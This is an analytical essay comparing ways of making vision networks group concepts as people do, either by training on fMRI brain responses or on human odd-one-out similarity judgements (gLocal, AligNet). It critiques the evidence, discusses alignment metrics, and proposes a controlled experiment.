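Chen and colleagues averaged the score over 100 random samples of 10,000 human judgements each, and over the networks trained on the three participants' recordings. A sample of that size has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so a lucky sample can't explain the gain, though there is more doubt about what is being compared.

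### Which network scored 43.74%

The preprint's main text attributes the difference between the two scores to brain supervision and gives a p-value of 7.56 × 10⁻⁹⁷. The statistics section reports the same p-value for a comparison between brain-supervised CLIP-base and CLIP-large, and lists no comparison with the original CLIP-base. The 43.74% may therefore be the score of a larger network. If so, the 6.2-point difference combines the effects of brain training and a different backbone.

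Larger networks don't always do better on this task. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested three classifiers with the same design and training pictures. The smallest scored 39.28%, and the two larger ones scored 34.92% and 34.84%. If CLIP follows the same pattern, the original CLIP-base would score above 43.74%, and the true gain would be smaller than 6.2 points.

The scoring method adds a second uncertainty because Chen and colleagues measured similarity by the dot product, a · b, which depends on the lengths of the embeddings as well as the angle between them. In the first toy network, the dot products were 24 for swan and owl, 9 for swan and hammer, and 12 for owl and hammer, so the hammer was the odd one out. Tripling the length of the hammer's embedding raises its dot products to 27 with the swan and 36 with the owl. This makes the owl and hammer the most similar pair and the swan the odd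 one out, although no angle has changed. Brain supervision could therefore raise the score partly by making the embeddings more equal in length. Scoring both networks again with cosine similarity would show how much of the gain remains.

The choice of backbone can also matter as much as brain supervision. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who also used dot products, report 51.24% for a base-sized DINOv2 that wasn't trained on brain data or human judgements, slightly higher than CLIP-base's score after brain supervision. Chen and colleagues don't report whether brain supervision raised DINOv2's own score.

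### Overlap with the training categories

The odd-one-out test covers all 1,854 THINGS concepts. Some of these are probably also among the 150 training categories, since both sets consist largely of common animals and objects. Chen and colleagues don't report the overlap, so the test isn't strictly on unseen concepts.

The effect of this overlap can be roughly bounded by assuming that every training category has exactly one counterpart in THINGS. The chance that a random triplet contains none of these concepts is then about (1,704/1,854)³, or 78%, so at most 22% of triplets would include a training concept, and fewer than 2% would include two or more. If the network had improved only on triplets with a training concept, its accuracy on them would need to have risen by about 28 points to produce the overall gain.

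If the gain is real, most of it therefore probably comes from triplets that contain only other concepts. Many of those concepts will still resemble training concepts, as a goose resembles a duck. Chen and colleagues could settle the narrower question about overlap without new data by removing the overlapping concepts and recalculating the score.

### Fitting a network to judgements

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) developed an influential early version of behavioural supervision in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. They left the network unchanged and learned a linear transformation of its embeddings, which replaces each number in an embedding with a weighted combination of all the numbers in it.

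The transformation turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities:

probability of pairing a and b = exp(S(a, b)) / sum of exp(S) over the three pairs

Here S is the similarity between two transformed embeddings. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the pair the person left together. Suppose someone rejects the hammer, and S is 2 for swan and owl and 1 for each of the other pairs. The probability for swan and owl is then 0.58, and the loss is 0.55. Raising their similarity to 3 raises the probability to 0.79 and lowers the loss to 0.24.

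Fitting only this loss worked well for odd-one-out choices but damaged the embeddings. Only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour. The judgements come from random triplets, which mostly require broad distinctions, so fitting them does little to preserve finer ones, such as the difference between two breeds of dog.

The team's solution, called gLocal, adds two terms:

total loss = (1 − α) × judgement loss + α × neighbour loss + λ × (distance of the transformation from simple rescaling)

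The neighbour loss compares each picture's similarities to other pictures before and after the transformation, giving most weight to its closest neighbours. The last term discourages changes that aren't needed to fit the human judgements. With gLocal, 76.3% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour.

The table gives the results for CLIP ViT-L/14, the design that Chen and colleagues call CLIP-large.

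| | Original | Judgement loss with a simple penalty | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, new objects | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Accuracy with five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection score | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

gLocal agreed with people almost as well as the simpler transformation and improved the other tasks instead of harming one of them. Anomaly detection means recognising that a picture doesn't belong to a familiar class. The odd-one-out test used objects that the transformation had not been fitted to, so the 13-point gain is a gain on new concepts.

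The improvement also held for other measures of similarity. In three further datasets, where people had arranged pictures on a screen or rated the similarity of pairs, the correlations between CLIP's similarities and people's rose from 0.26–0.36 to 0.64–0.73.

As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal to deliberately wrong answers, in which the odd one out was never the picture people had chosen. This either left the embeddings unchanged or made them considerably worse for other tasks. The benefit of gLocal therefore depends on the content of the human judgements.

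gLocal was less useful for networks trained only on ImageNet. It helped them with broad categories but hardly affected the other few-shot tests. The team suspects that those networks lack some of the features people use, which a linear transformation can't supply. Brain-in-the-loop supervision has much the same limit, because it too works on the output of a fixed backbone.

### Using a fitted model to label more pictures

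Changing the whole network requires far more examples than the 1,854 objects in THINGS. In their later study, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks directly on the THINGS judgements, and the networks overfitted even with a strong penalty on changing their parameters. One-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below its starting level in almost every case.

Their method, AligNet, avoids this by producing artificial judgements:

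1. Fit a linear transformation of SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on pictures and text, to the THINGS judgements. This raises its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.24% to 61.7%.
2. Use this fitted network, the teacher, to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters. Draw ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. Have the teacher give a probability to each of the three possible pairs in every triplet.
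4. Train a second network, the student, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving its parameters far from their original values.

The probabilities carry more information than a single choice. For a swan, an owl and a hammer, nearly all the probability should go to the pair of birds. For a swan, an owl and a duck, people disagree, and the student should learn to reproduce that uncertainty. The team therefore fitted the teacher to estimated probabilities of people's choices rather than to individual answers.

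The team also trained students on a version of SigLIP that had not been fitted to human judgements, to check whether a student could improve simply because its teacher is a strong network. The table compares the students' odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS.

| Student | Original | Teacher not fitted to judgements | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 34.92% | 47.47% | 60.45% |
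| DINOv2 | 51.24% | 49.49% | 62.13% |
| SigLIP | 43.20% | 46.44% | 62.54% |

About half of the classifier's improvement appeared without any human judgements. For SigLIP the share was about a sixth, and DINOv2 got slightly worse until the teacher was trained on human judgements. The judgements therefore account for most of the gain in SigLIP and DINOv2, the two stronger networks. Both finish within five points of the ceiling, compared with about six points below it for the classifier.

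#### Results on other judgements

The teacher model was trained on judgements about the THINGS objects, so other collections are a harder test. The same classifier's correlation with people's arrangements of pictures rose from 0.06 to 0.75 in one collection and from 0.05 to 0.66 in another. DINOv2 started much higher and ended at about the same level.

On *Levels*, the collection that separates broad from fine distinctions, AligNet helped most with triplets from broadly different categories. No original network scored above 58% on these triplets. After AligNet, all the students scored between 65% and 69%, above the 62% agreement between individual people and the majority. Scores on fine distinctions improved less, and one network, an earlier version of DINO, didn't improve on them at all.

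AligNet also made the students uncertain about the same triplets as people. Participants in *Levels* took longer over difficult choices, and for broad categories their response times correlated with the students' uncertainty at about 0.5, compared with below 0.2 for the original networks. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because two networks can make the same choices with very different degrees of certainty.

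In these tests, training on language narrowed the gap but did not close it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced, scored 61.3% on the broad triplets, higher than any of the original vision networks but lower than all the AligNet students.

### Effects on other tasks

AligNet increased networks' agreement with people mostly without weakening their useful abilities. One-shot accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose for every network in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The student networks also did better when a category's test pictures showed different kinds of object from its training pictures, such as new breeds of dog.

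SigLIP became slightly worse at recognising objects in noisy or blurred pictures and in drawings and sculptures. gLocal was similarly weak on fine distinctions, lowering one CLIP network's five-example accuracy on textures from 69.49% to 68.44%. These losses are small compared with the 20 points that CLIP ViT-L/14 lost when the team fitted it to the judgements without protecting its local structure.

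Much of AligNet's benefit for few-shot learning came from having a strong teacher. Students of a teacher that hadn't been fitted to human judgements improved nearly as much, although fitting the teacher still helped in 80 of 110 comparisons. Few-shot accuracy is therefore a weak guide to whether a network has become more human-like. Agreement with human judgements separated the two kinds of student much more clearly.

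Other researchers train networks on judgements about whole pictures. DreamSim, which Chong and colleagues used to estimate similarities, was trained this way. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), Sundaram and colleagues found in 2024 that networks aligned in this way were better at counting objects, finding pictures of a particular object and dividing a picture into its parts. These tasks depend more on details within a picture than on broad categories, so training on human judgements can also help with tasks that don't resemble the judgements.

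Training to predict brain responses has had a less favourable effect on task performance. Gokce and colleagues found a 1.4-point loss of ImageNet accuracy in ViT-S, and accuracy fell with each of the six datasets they used. AligNet, however, raised accuracy on six variants of ImageNet by an average of 2.6 points across the networks tested. The loss functions and test sets differ, so these figures don't show that brain data are inherently harmful. Chen and colleagues' one-shot gains suggest that a different method can avoid the loss of accuracy, at least for broad categories.

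### Which scores are comparable

The table shows the main odd-one-out results. The last column is the share of the gap that training closed between the original score and the 66.67% ceiling.

| Study and network | Training signal | Before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CLIP-base | fMRI | 43.74%, possibly CLIP-large | 49.94% | 27% |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues, gLocal, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Judgements | 46.71% | 60.05% | 67% |
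| Muttenthaler and colleagues, AligNet, DINOv2 | Judgements, through a teacher | 51.24% | 62.13% | 71% |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues, AligNet, SigLIP | Judgements, through a teacher | 43.20% | 62.54% | 82% |

The before-and-after comparisons within the gLocal and AligNet studies are sound, because each uses one network and one scoring method. Comparisons between studies are rougher, because gLocal uses cosine similarity and tests only on objects left out of fitting, while the other two studies use dot products. If the 43.74% is CLIP-large's score, the same network scored three points higher in the gLocal study, at 46.71%. That difference would come from scoring and test objects alone, and it is about half the gain that Chen and colleagues report.

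The scores also measure different things. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) distinguishes a zero-shot score, which uses a network's own similarities, from a probing score, which is calculated after fitting a transformation to human judgements. To avoid inflating the probing score, it fits the transformation on one group of objects and tests it on a separate group. Chen and colleagues' 49.94% is a zero-shot score, because their network was never trained on human judgements. gLocal's 60.05% is a probing score, and would be expected to be higher because gLocal was trained on the task used to test it.

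Even so, the difference of ten points or more is too large for the scoring method to explain. Human judgements are clearly a stronger signal than brain recordings for producing odd-one-out choices like people's, on current evidence. It is less clear which is better per hour of data collection, or for aspects of similarity that the task doesn't measure.

A single task is also a narrow measure of agreement with people. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared how several tests rank networks. Results on its own learning tasks had a correlation of 0.54 with zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy, even though both used THINGS pictures and the learning tasks' correct answers came from the odd-one-out data. The correlation was 0.35 with a separate set of similarity judgements, −0.48 with a measure of whether networks use the same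 parts of a picture as people, and absent with a test of fine distinctions. A network can therefore become more human-like on one test and less so on another. gLocal and AligNet have support from several kinds of judgement, while brain-in-the-loop supervision has been tested on only one.

A fair comparison would start with the same frozen CLIP and train the same small image encoder on either fMRI data or judgements about the same 150 categories. It would then test both versions on the same new concepts and score them in the same way. Chen and colleagues cite gLocal but don't include it as a baseline.

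### The same choice for different reasons

An odd-one-out score counts how often a network and a person make the same choice, even if their reasons differ. Given a strawberry, a tomato and a hammer, a person might reject the hammer because it isn't food, while a network might reject it because it isn't red. Given a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, the same criteria would lead the person to reject the fire engine and the network to reject the banana.

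Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind such choices. They computed the answers of VGG-16, an older network trained on class labels, to 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. They then fitted one model to these answers and another to the 4.7 million human ones. Like the model Hebart and colleagues used, each predicts choices from scores on a limited number of dimensions. They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

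Two raters judged whether the highest-scoring pictures on each dimension shared a meaning, such as being food, or an appearance, such as being round or green. Most of the human dimensions reflected meaning. The network's dimensions were more often visual or a mix of the two, and were harder to interpret overall. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, and a separate check based on each dimension's text labels matched the raters' judgements.

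Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with human ones and found substantial differences, even though some of the network's dimensions had looked very human at first. They had traced which parts of a picture affected each dimension and generated new pictures to maximise it, and both methods seemed to confirm the labels that people had given. A plausible label therefore doesn't guarantee that a network and a person use a property in the same way.

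These results come from networks without brain supervision, but they raise the question of what caused the rise from 43.74% to 49.94%. Brain supervision may have made the model give more weight to meaning, or it may have strengthened visual features that often coincide with meaning, such as faces and bodies, which are prominent in fMRI data from the areas used for training. Either change could produce the same score, but applying Mahner and colleagues' method to CLIP-base before and after training would help to distinguish them without new recordings or judgements.

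### Choosing between judgements and brain data

If a network should group things as people do, people's similarity judgements measure that goal directly. They are also cheap by the standards of brain imaging. Each *Levels* participant completed 330 triplets in about 45 minutes for £7.70, so 10,000 judgements would cost roughly £230 in pay. Scanning one person for the Kyoto training set took about 16 hours and produced 6,000 noisy responses. Judgements are still expensive compared with class labels, and Chong and colleagues describe collecting them for thousands of pictures as onerous. AligNet reduces this problem by fitting a teacher model to judgements and using it to label the rest. The same idea could work with a teacher fitted to fMRI distances instead.

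Chen and colleagues also prefer brain data because they consider the brain's similarity structure a more universal signal. They describe earlier work on matching human behaviour, including gLocal, as often specific to one task. The results for gLocal and AligNet don't support this contrast. Both learned from odd-one-out choices and improved on other similarity tasks and few-shot learning, and gLocal also improved on anomaly detection. So far, there is broader evidence that behavioural supervision generalises than that brain supervision does.

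A clear practical advantage of brain data is that nobody has to report a similarity. The Kyoto participants only watched for repeated pictures, so their brain responses can't reflect how they understood a question about similarity. An odd-one-out choice, by contrast, depends on the third picture and perhaps on the instructions. Recordings can also come from animals, as in Dapello and colleagues' work with macaques, or from people who can't easily make thousands of judgements.

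The stronger argument is that brain activity contains useful structure that judgements miss. There is good evidence that the two differ, since distances between fMRI patterns correlate only weakly with the same person's judgements, and noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference. But the difference may not be useful. If visual cortex groups pictures by faces and bodies while people group them by what things are, copying the brain could make a network's judgements less like people's.

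Two results hint that brain recordings could offer something more useful. Charest and colleagues found a link between a person's brain responses and that person's own way of judging similarity. Pooled judgements can't provide this information, although judgements from the same person could. Chong and colleagues' tuned encoding models outperformed DreamSim, but this is weaker evidence because the advantage may not come from the brain data.

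The direct way to test whether brain data adds anything to judgements is to train one network on judgements alone and another on both, then compare how well each agrees with new judgements. A third network, trained on judgements plus brain responses shuffled among the pictures, would show whether any improvement came from the recordings. Neither Chen and colleagues nor either of the Muttenthaler studies combined the two signals in this way. gLocal already scores 60% on the THINGS test and AligNet 62%, which leaves little room for brain data to help. It would be better to test brain data on fine distinctions and differences between individuals, where behavioural supervision has gained less.

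## Whether the brain signal causes the gains

Chen and colleagues compare each backbone with and without their procedure, but the two versions differ in more than the brain data. The version with brain supervision also has an extra image encoder, which was trained on labelled pictures. The paper reports no control that keeps the same encoder, pictures and labels but scrambles or replaces the recordings, so the gains could come from any combination of the labels, a hierarchy that many other sources share with the brain, and a side effect of extra training. The fall in Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance could also come from changes in the brain embeddings rather than in the network's.

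### Category labels

If labels produce the gains, training the same image encoder to separate the 150 categories without any fMRI data should work about as well. Learning to classify could bring the encoder's concept similarities closer to people's even though labels don't identify swans and owls as birds, because it teaches a network to ignore whatever varies within a category, such as the background.

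In the earlier example with two features, a large background feature put the swan at a distance of 10 from the owl but only 1 from the hammer. If label training shrinks that feature to a twentieth of its size, the swan is 0.5 from the owl and still 1 from the hammer. The swan is now closer to the owl than to the hammer, although the training included no information that the two birds belong together.

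There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Takahashi and colleagues found that SimCLR networks matched people's arrangement of objects much better after further training on class labels. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares a label-trained network, CATS Net, with brain data.

CATS Net learns a list of 20 numbers for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. One module turns this list into control signals for a second module, which classifies a picture as belonging to the category or not. Training alternates between adjusting the modules and adjusting the lists, and uses no brain data or similarity judgements.

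Guo and colleagues trained 30 copies of their network from different starting values and averaged their RDMs. The average correlated at 0.29 with an RDM derived from the THINGS odd-one-out judgements. They also compared the networks with fMRI data from 26 people naming pictures of 95 objects. In the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, which includes the later visual areas, the correlation was tiny but statistically significant, at 0.04, after they removed what the network's input features could explain. The test treats the 30 networks as the sample, so it shows that the result would hold for new networks but not whether it would hold for new people.

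CATS Net shows that a model can come to resemble the brain to some degree without brain data, but it doesn't show that labels could produce gains as large as those from brain-in-the-loop supervision.

A direct control would replace every brain response with a learned vector for its category. A second would keep the recordings but reassign them between categories as whole blocks, for example by pairing all the responses to swans with pictures of hammers. The labels would stay consistent and the noise would be the same, but the brain's relations between categories would be wrong. If the gains remained, the recordings would have served only as labels.

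Shuffling individual responses at random would be a worse control for this method. Pictures of swans would be paired with a mixture of responses to hammers, harps and goats, which would destroy the labels as well as the relations between concepts. The network would probably get worse, and the real recordings would look valuable even if they had contributed only the labels.

### Any sensible hierarchy

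The brain data may supply real information about how concepts relate that is also available elsewhere. The clearest division in the brain RDM is between animals and artefacts, and WordNet and text embeddings also contain this division. If this explanation is right, distances from WordNet or text embeddings should work as well as distances from the brain data. Brain supervision would then be effective but unnecessary, since WordNet is free.

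Guo and colleagues fixed the concept vectors in advance, trained CATS Net on 99 of 100 categories, and then gave it the vector for the missing one. With vectors from Word2Vec, which learns from the words that occur near each other in text, the network judged pictures of the missing category correctly 74.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With vectors derived from people's similarity judgements, it scored 69.7%. Accuracy varied a lot between categories, so the difference between the two scores may not mean much, but the network could clearly use structure learned from text. They didn't try vectors derived from brain recordings.

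Researchers who train speech models on fMRI data already use controls of this kind. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) includes one baseline trained on the same audio without brain data and another that learns from a language model's representations. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) includes a baseline whose targets come from a larger speech model.

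#### The Platonic brain bridge

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, tested whether the brain's organisation can improve large models that process video, sound and text. They started from a standard division of the human cortex into seven networks, such as the visual network. They labelled eight-second windows of the television series *Friends* with the network that was most active in four viewers. A language model then wrote a multiple-choice question about each window to test the abilities associated with that network.

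Zhang and colleagues added seven small modules, called experts, to each of three frozen models, and trained each expert on the questions for one brain network. After further training on five public benchmarks, the models with these experts were on average 3.26 percentage points more accurate than models with randomly initialised experts. They scored higher in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and tied in the other.

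But the random experts did not go through the first stage of training, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of grouping questions by brain network from the benefit of training on more questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose training experts on the same questions in random groups, or in groups based on cognitive abilities.

A more direct test of the map from brain networks to experts used the *Friends* questions that the system had trained on. The table gives the real map's advantage in percentage points.

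| Compared with | Advantage of the real map |
|---|---|
| A map that spreads questions evenly over the experts | 1.14 to 1.91 on the three models |
| A rotated map, which sends each network's questions to another network's expert | 0.72 to 2.12, not significant on one model |
| 20 random maps, tested on one model | More accurate than all 20 |

This is evidence that the map matters, but not necessarily that a map based on the brain is especially good. Each expert was trained on one group of questions, so sending those questions to other experts should lower accuracy however the groups were formed. Experts trained on questions about music, faces and conversation might well show the same drop. On the public benchmarks, using the brain map to assign questions to experts added little in most cases. Most of the benefit came from the first stage of training, which lacks a proper control.

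### Extra training as regularisation

Regularisation is anything in training that stops a network from fitting its examples too closely. An extra target can have this effect even if its content is meaningless. If regularisation explains the gains, random or permuted targets should work nearly as well as real brain data.

In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to sort photographs into 100 classes. For the first 10 of 100 passes through the data, the networks were also trained to match a table of how similarly neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1) responded to each pair of 270 other photographs. This extra target made the networks more accurate, but so did a table computed from random numbers with the same mean and variance as the neural data.

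The arithmetic suggests why. For long lists of random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity between any two lists is roughly

similarity = μ² / (μ² + σ²)

The neural data had a mean of 0.495 and a standard deviation of 0.582, which gives a similarity of 0.42. Training with the random table therefore pushed the network to keep every pair of pictures moderately similar, whatever they showed. This discouraged the network from representing all pictures in nearly the same way. Federer and colleagues found that networks trained with the V1 target had more varied activity, and they suggest that this partly explains the improvement.

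When the networks trained on V1 data made mistakes, they were also more likely to choose a class from the correct broad category. V1 is an early visual area and is unlikely to provide information about broad categories, so better performance on them is weak evidence that a network learned them from the brain.

*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) tested a similar method with recordings from mouse visual cortex. Training a network on the neural similarities made it more resistant to random noise in pictures. Training on a shuffled version of them also helped, but less. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) says the shuffled data did not give "similar benefits", which is fair but omits that they gave some.

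Other experiments found no benefit from mismatched brain data. Ying and colleagues shifted their fMRI recordings in time, so each target was a real response from the right person but to the wrong part of the film. This is a stricter control than shuffling because it preserves how smoothly brain activity changes. Training on the correct responses had improved the correlation with brain activity by 0.0356, but training on the shifted ones made it 0.0733 lower than in a matched model whose added parameters stayed fixed. The correlation was lower in 996 of 1,000 brain areas. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* also reports that training on permuted fMRI targets substantially worsens a model's match to the brain, and Gokce and colleagues found the same for vision networks.

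These results seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. Scrambled data did harm in studies that measured how well a model predicts brain activity, which training on the wrong responses should make worse. It helped in studies that measured classification or resistance to noise. Most of Chen and colleagues' tests are classification tests, so we can learn little about them from the success of permutation controls in brain prediction. However, Federer and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and large pretrained backbones may benefit less from regularisation.

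### Movement in the brain embedding

The GW distance may have fallen because the fMRI encoder became more like the network. If so, the network's agreement with the voxel RDM should hardly have changed. Training on a fixed brain RDM would control for this.

Such movement wouldn't explain the gains in the one-shot and odd-one-out tests, which don't use the fMRI encoder. Those gains would need another explanation, such as the labels. Labels could improve the image embeddings while the fMRI encoder learns to match them. The GW distance would then fall as accuracy rose, even if the network had learned nothing from the brain data.

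A simple check would be to compute an RDM from the trained fMRI encoder's embeddings of the 50 test responses. If this RDM resembles the original CLIP's RDM more than the voxel RDM does, the encoder has moved the representation of the brain responses towards CLIP's.

### Why a higher alignment score is weak evidence

Even if a network matched a fixed brain RDM better after training, that wouldn't show it had become more like the brain in the ways that matter, because very different networks can get similar scores.

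*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with fMRI data from ten people watching three-second videos. The best matches included a network trained on video without labels, versions of CLIP, and a network trained to infer a scene's three-dimensional layout. For most brain regions, several networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. When scored on how well they predicted brain responses, the best networks matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did, which leaves little room to tell the networks apart. RSA scores were still below that level.

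Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test, called alignment pattern analysis. It compares one region with every region of another person's visual cortex and treats the resulting list of scores as that region's pattern. A network layer that truly resembles the region should have a similar pattern. These made-up scores show how the test works:

| | Score with V1 | Score with V4 | Score with face area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
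|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V1 in another person's brain** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |
| **Network A** | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| **Network B** | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.50 |

Both networks match V1 equally well, but Network B matches every other region just as well, so it probably contains a broad mixture of visual features rather than the ones specific to V1. In the real data, the brain patterns were very consistent from person to person, and no network fully reproduced them. The video networks with the highest ordinary scores did poorly for most regions.

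Chen and colleagues could apply this test because the Kyoto recordings cover the whole visual cortex. If brain supervision works as intended, the network's match to the object, face and place areas should improve more than its match to V1. An equal improvement everywhere would suggest a more general change, such as less noise from irrelevant features.

#### High scores without the relevant information

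In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them directly to raise their similarity to electrode recordings from monkeys. As the score rose, they checked whether a simple classifier could read the relevant information from the numbers, such as which category of object the monkey had seen. With some similarity measures, the score came close to its maximum of 1 while the numbers still held much less of this information than the recordings did. One of these measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Dapello and colleagues used as a training loss.

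The cause is that CKA depends mostly on the directions along which the data vary most. Cloos and colleagues show that if noise replaces one direction, the score becomes approximately

CKA = (sum of squared variances of the other directions) / (sum of all squared variances)

Suppose the division between animals and artefacts has a variance of 10, and the division between birds and hoofed animals has a variance of 1. Replacing the smaller division with noise destroys the distinction between a swan and a goat, but CKA falls only to 100/101, or 0.99. Angular Procrustes, a stricter measure, rotates one set of embeddings to fit the other as closely as possible, then scores how well they match. By the formulas in the same paper, this score would fall to about 0.73.

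This is a realistic concern for brain supervision, since the contrast between animals and artefacts is prominent in the brain data. Cloos and colleagues didn't test RSA or GW distance, but both give extra weight to large differences, so they probably have a similar weakness. There is also no fixed threshold for a good score. With angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 might be good for one of the monkey datasets, while another required more than 0.8.

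#### Fitting before scoring

Fitting a network to human data before scoring it makes its score even harder to interpret. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 networks to the THINGS odd-one-out judgements with a linear transformation, much as Muttenthaler and colleagues did. They then used each fitted network to generate artificial judgements, and checked whether the same network, refitted from scratch, predicted them best. Even with millions of judgements, it did so less than 80% of the time. The transformation changes the networks' similarity structures so much that a different network can predict the judgements better than the one that generated them.

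### The case for alignment scores

The results also support a more favourable reading. Guessing among 20 networks would find the correct one 5% of the time, so a success rate approaching 80% means the scores contain a lot of information. Avitan and Golan also consider a high score unlikely to arise by chance when the network has not been fitted to the data. Chen and colleagues' odd-one-out score was obtained without such fitting.

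Fitting can be justified too. Even a network that processes pictures much as people do is unlikely to weight every feature as they do, and people differ from each other. A measure with no flexibility would penalise such a network for differences that don't matter.

Whether a score is good enough also depends on what the network is for. Höfling and colleagues distinguish networks used to predict brain activity from networks meant to work like a brain, and accept that ordinary scores may be enough for the first kind. If the goal is a network that groups concepts as people do, agreement with people's judgements measures this directly, and the network doesn't have to do it the way the brain does. The criticisms therefore apply more to the GW distance and the brain RDM than to the odd-one-out test.

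There is also some evidence that brain alignment and ability are causally linked. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a way of training language models to match brain recordings less well, with a control trained the same way on permuted fMRI images. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that reducing alignment can lower average performance on a suite of more than 200 language tasks. They also deleted from one model the 98 features that best predicted brain activity, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell by 9.6 percentage points. Deleting equally active features that were less related to the brain lowered accuracy by only about half a point. But in their two other models, the two kinds of deletion had almost the same effect.

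The link between human-likeness and few-shot learning may be less simple than Chen and colleagues assume. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) derives and tests, on 491 networks, a U-shaped relationship in which networks very like or very unlike people learn better from a few examples than those in between. If that is right, better one-shot accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network has become more human-like.

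### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fair test needs more people than the Kyoto dataset has, and it needs to exclude whole broad categories from training. One workable design would use 12 people and 300 THINGS concepts, 15 from each of 20 broad categories. Each person would see four photographs of every concept, five times each. That gives 6,000 responses per person, as many as in the Kyoto training set, so scanning should take a similar time, about 16 hours per person.

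Each round of training would use 160 concepts, ten from each of 16 broad categories. This would leave 80 new concepts from those categories and 60 from the four withheld categories. Five rounds would withhold each of the 20 categories once.

The experiment would have six arms, all using the same frozen CLIP-base, image encoder, labelled pictures and number of training steps. Each arm's result would be an average over several random starting points.

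| Arm | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Real responses | The brain-in-the-loop procedure as published |
| Swapped responses | The same, but with each concept's responses moved as a block to another concept |
| Labels only | One learned vector per concept in place of its brain responses |
| Brain distances | Labels, plus a fixed RDM computed from the person's voxels |
| Swapped distances | Labels, plus the same RDM with the concept names shuffled |
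| Text distances | Labels, plus a fixed RDM from text embeddings, with noise added until it is as unreliable as the brain RDM |

The primary outcome would be the difference in odd-one-out accuracy between real and swapped responses. The test would use triplets of the 80 new concepts in familiar categories, scored with cosine similarity. Few existing THINGS judgements involve only these concepts, so each round would need about 4,000 new judgements. At the rate paid for *Levels*, all 20,000 judgements would cost about £460. The secondary outcome would be the same comparison on the 60 concepts from withheld categories.

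Each person would count as one observation, however many triplets or training runs the experiment included. If the brain's relations between concepts made no difference, real responses would do better in at least 10 of the 12 people only about 2% of the time. It would also be sensible to decide in advance on the smallest gain worth having, perhaps two percentage points, which is about a third of the 6.2 that Chen and colleagues report.

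| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Real responses beat both swapped responses and labels only, and brain distances beat both swapped and text distances | The brain signal adds something that text lacks |
| Real responses, swapped responses and labels only all improve on the original CLIP by about the same amount, and no RDM adds to this | Category labels |
| Text distances do at least as well as brain distances, and both beat swapped distances | Any sensible hierarchy |
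| Swapped distances do as well as brain distances, and both beat labels only | Regularisation |
| Real responses do no better than swapped ones, but brain distances beat swapped distances | The brain data are useful, but the fMRI encoder moves towards the network and the procedure wastes them |

If brain distances don't help, the cause might be noise rather than a lack of useful structure. In the mouse experiment, similarities taken directly from the recordings helped less than similarities from a model that predicted the neural responses, which removed much of the noise. But noise alone can't explain the failure if equally noisy distances in the text arm still improve the network.

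Chen and colleagues could do part of the experiment without new scans. They could run the real, swapped and labels-only arms using data from the three people in the Kyoto dataset, then score them on the existing THINGS judgements, leaving out concepts that overlap with the training categories. Three people are too few to settle whether the brain signal causes the gains, but if the gains were just as large with swapped responses, there would be little reason to scan 12 more people.
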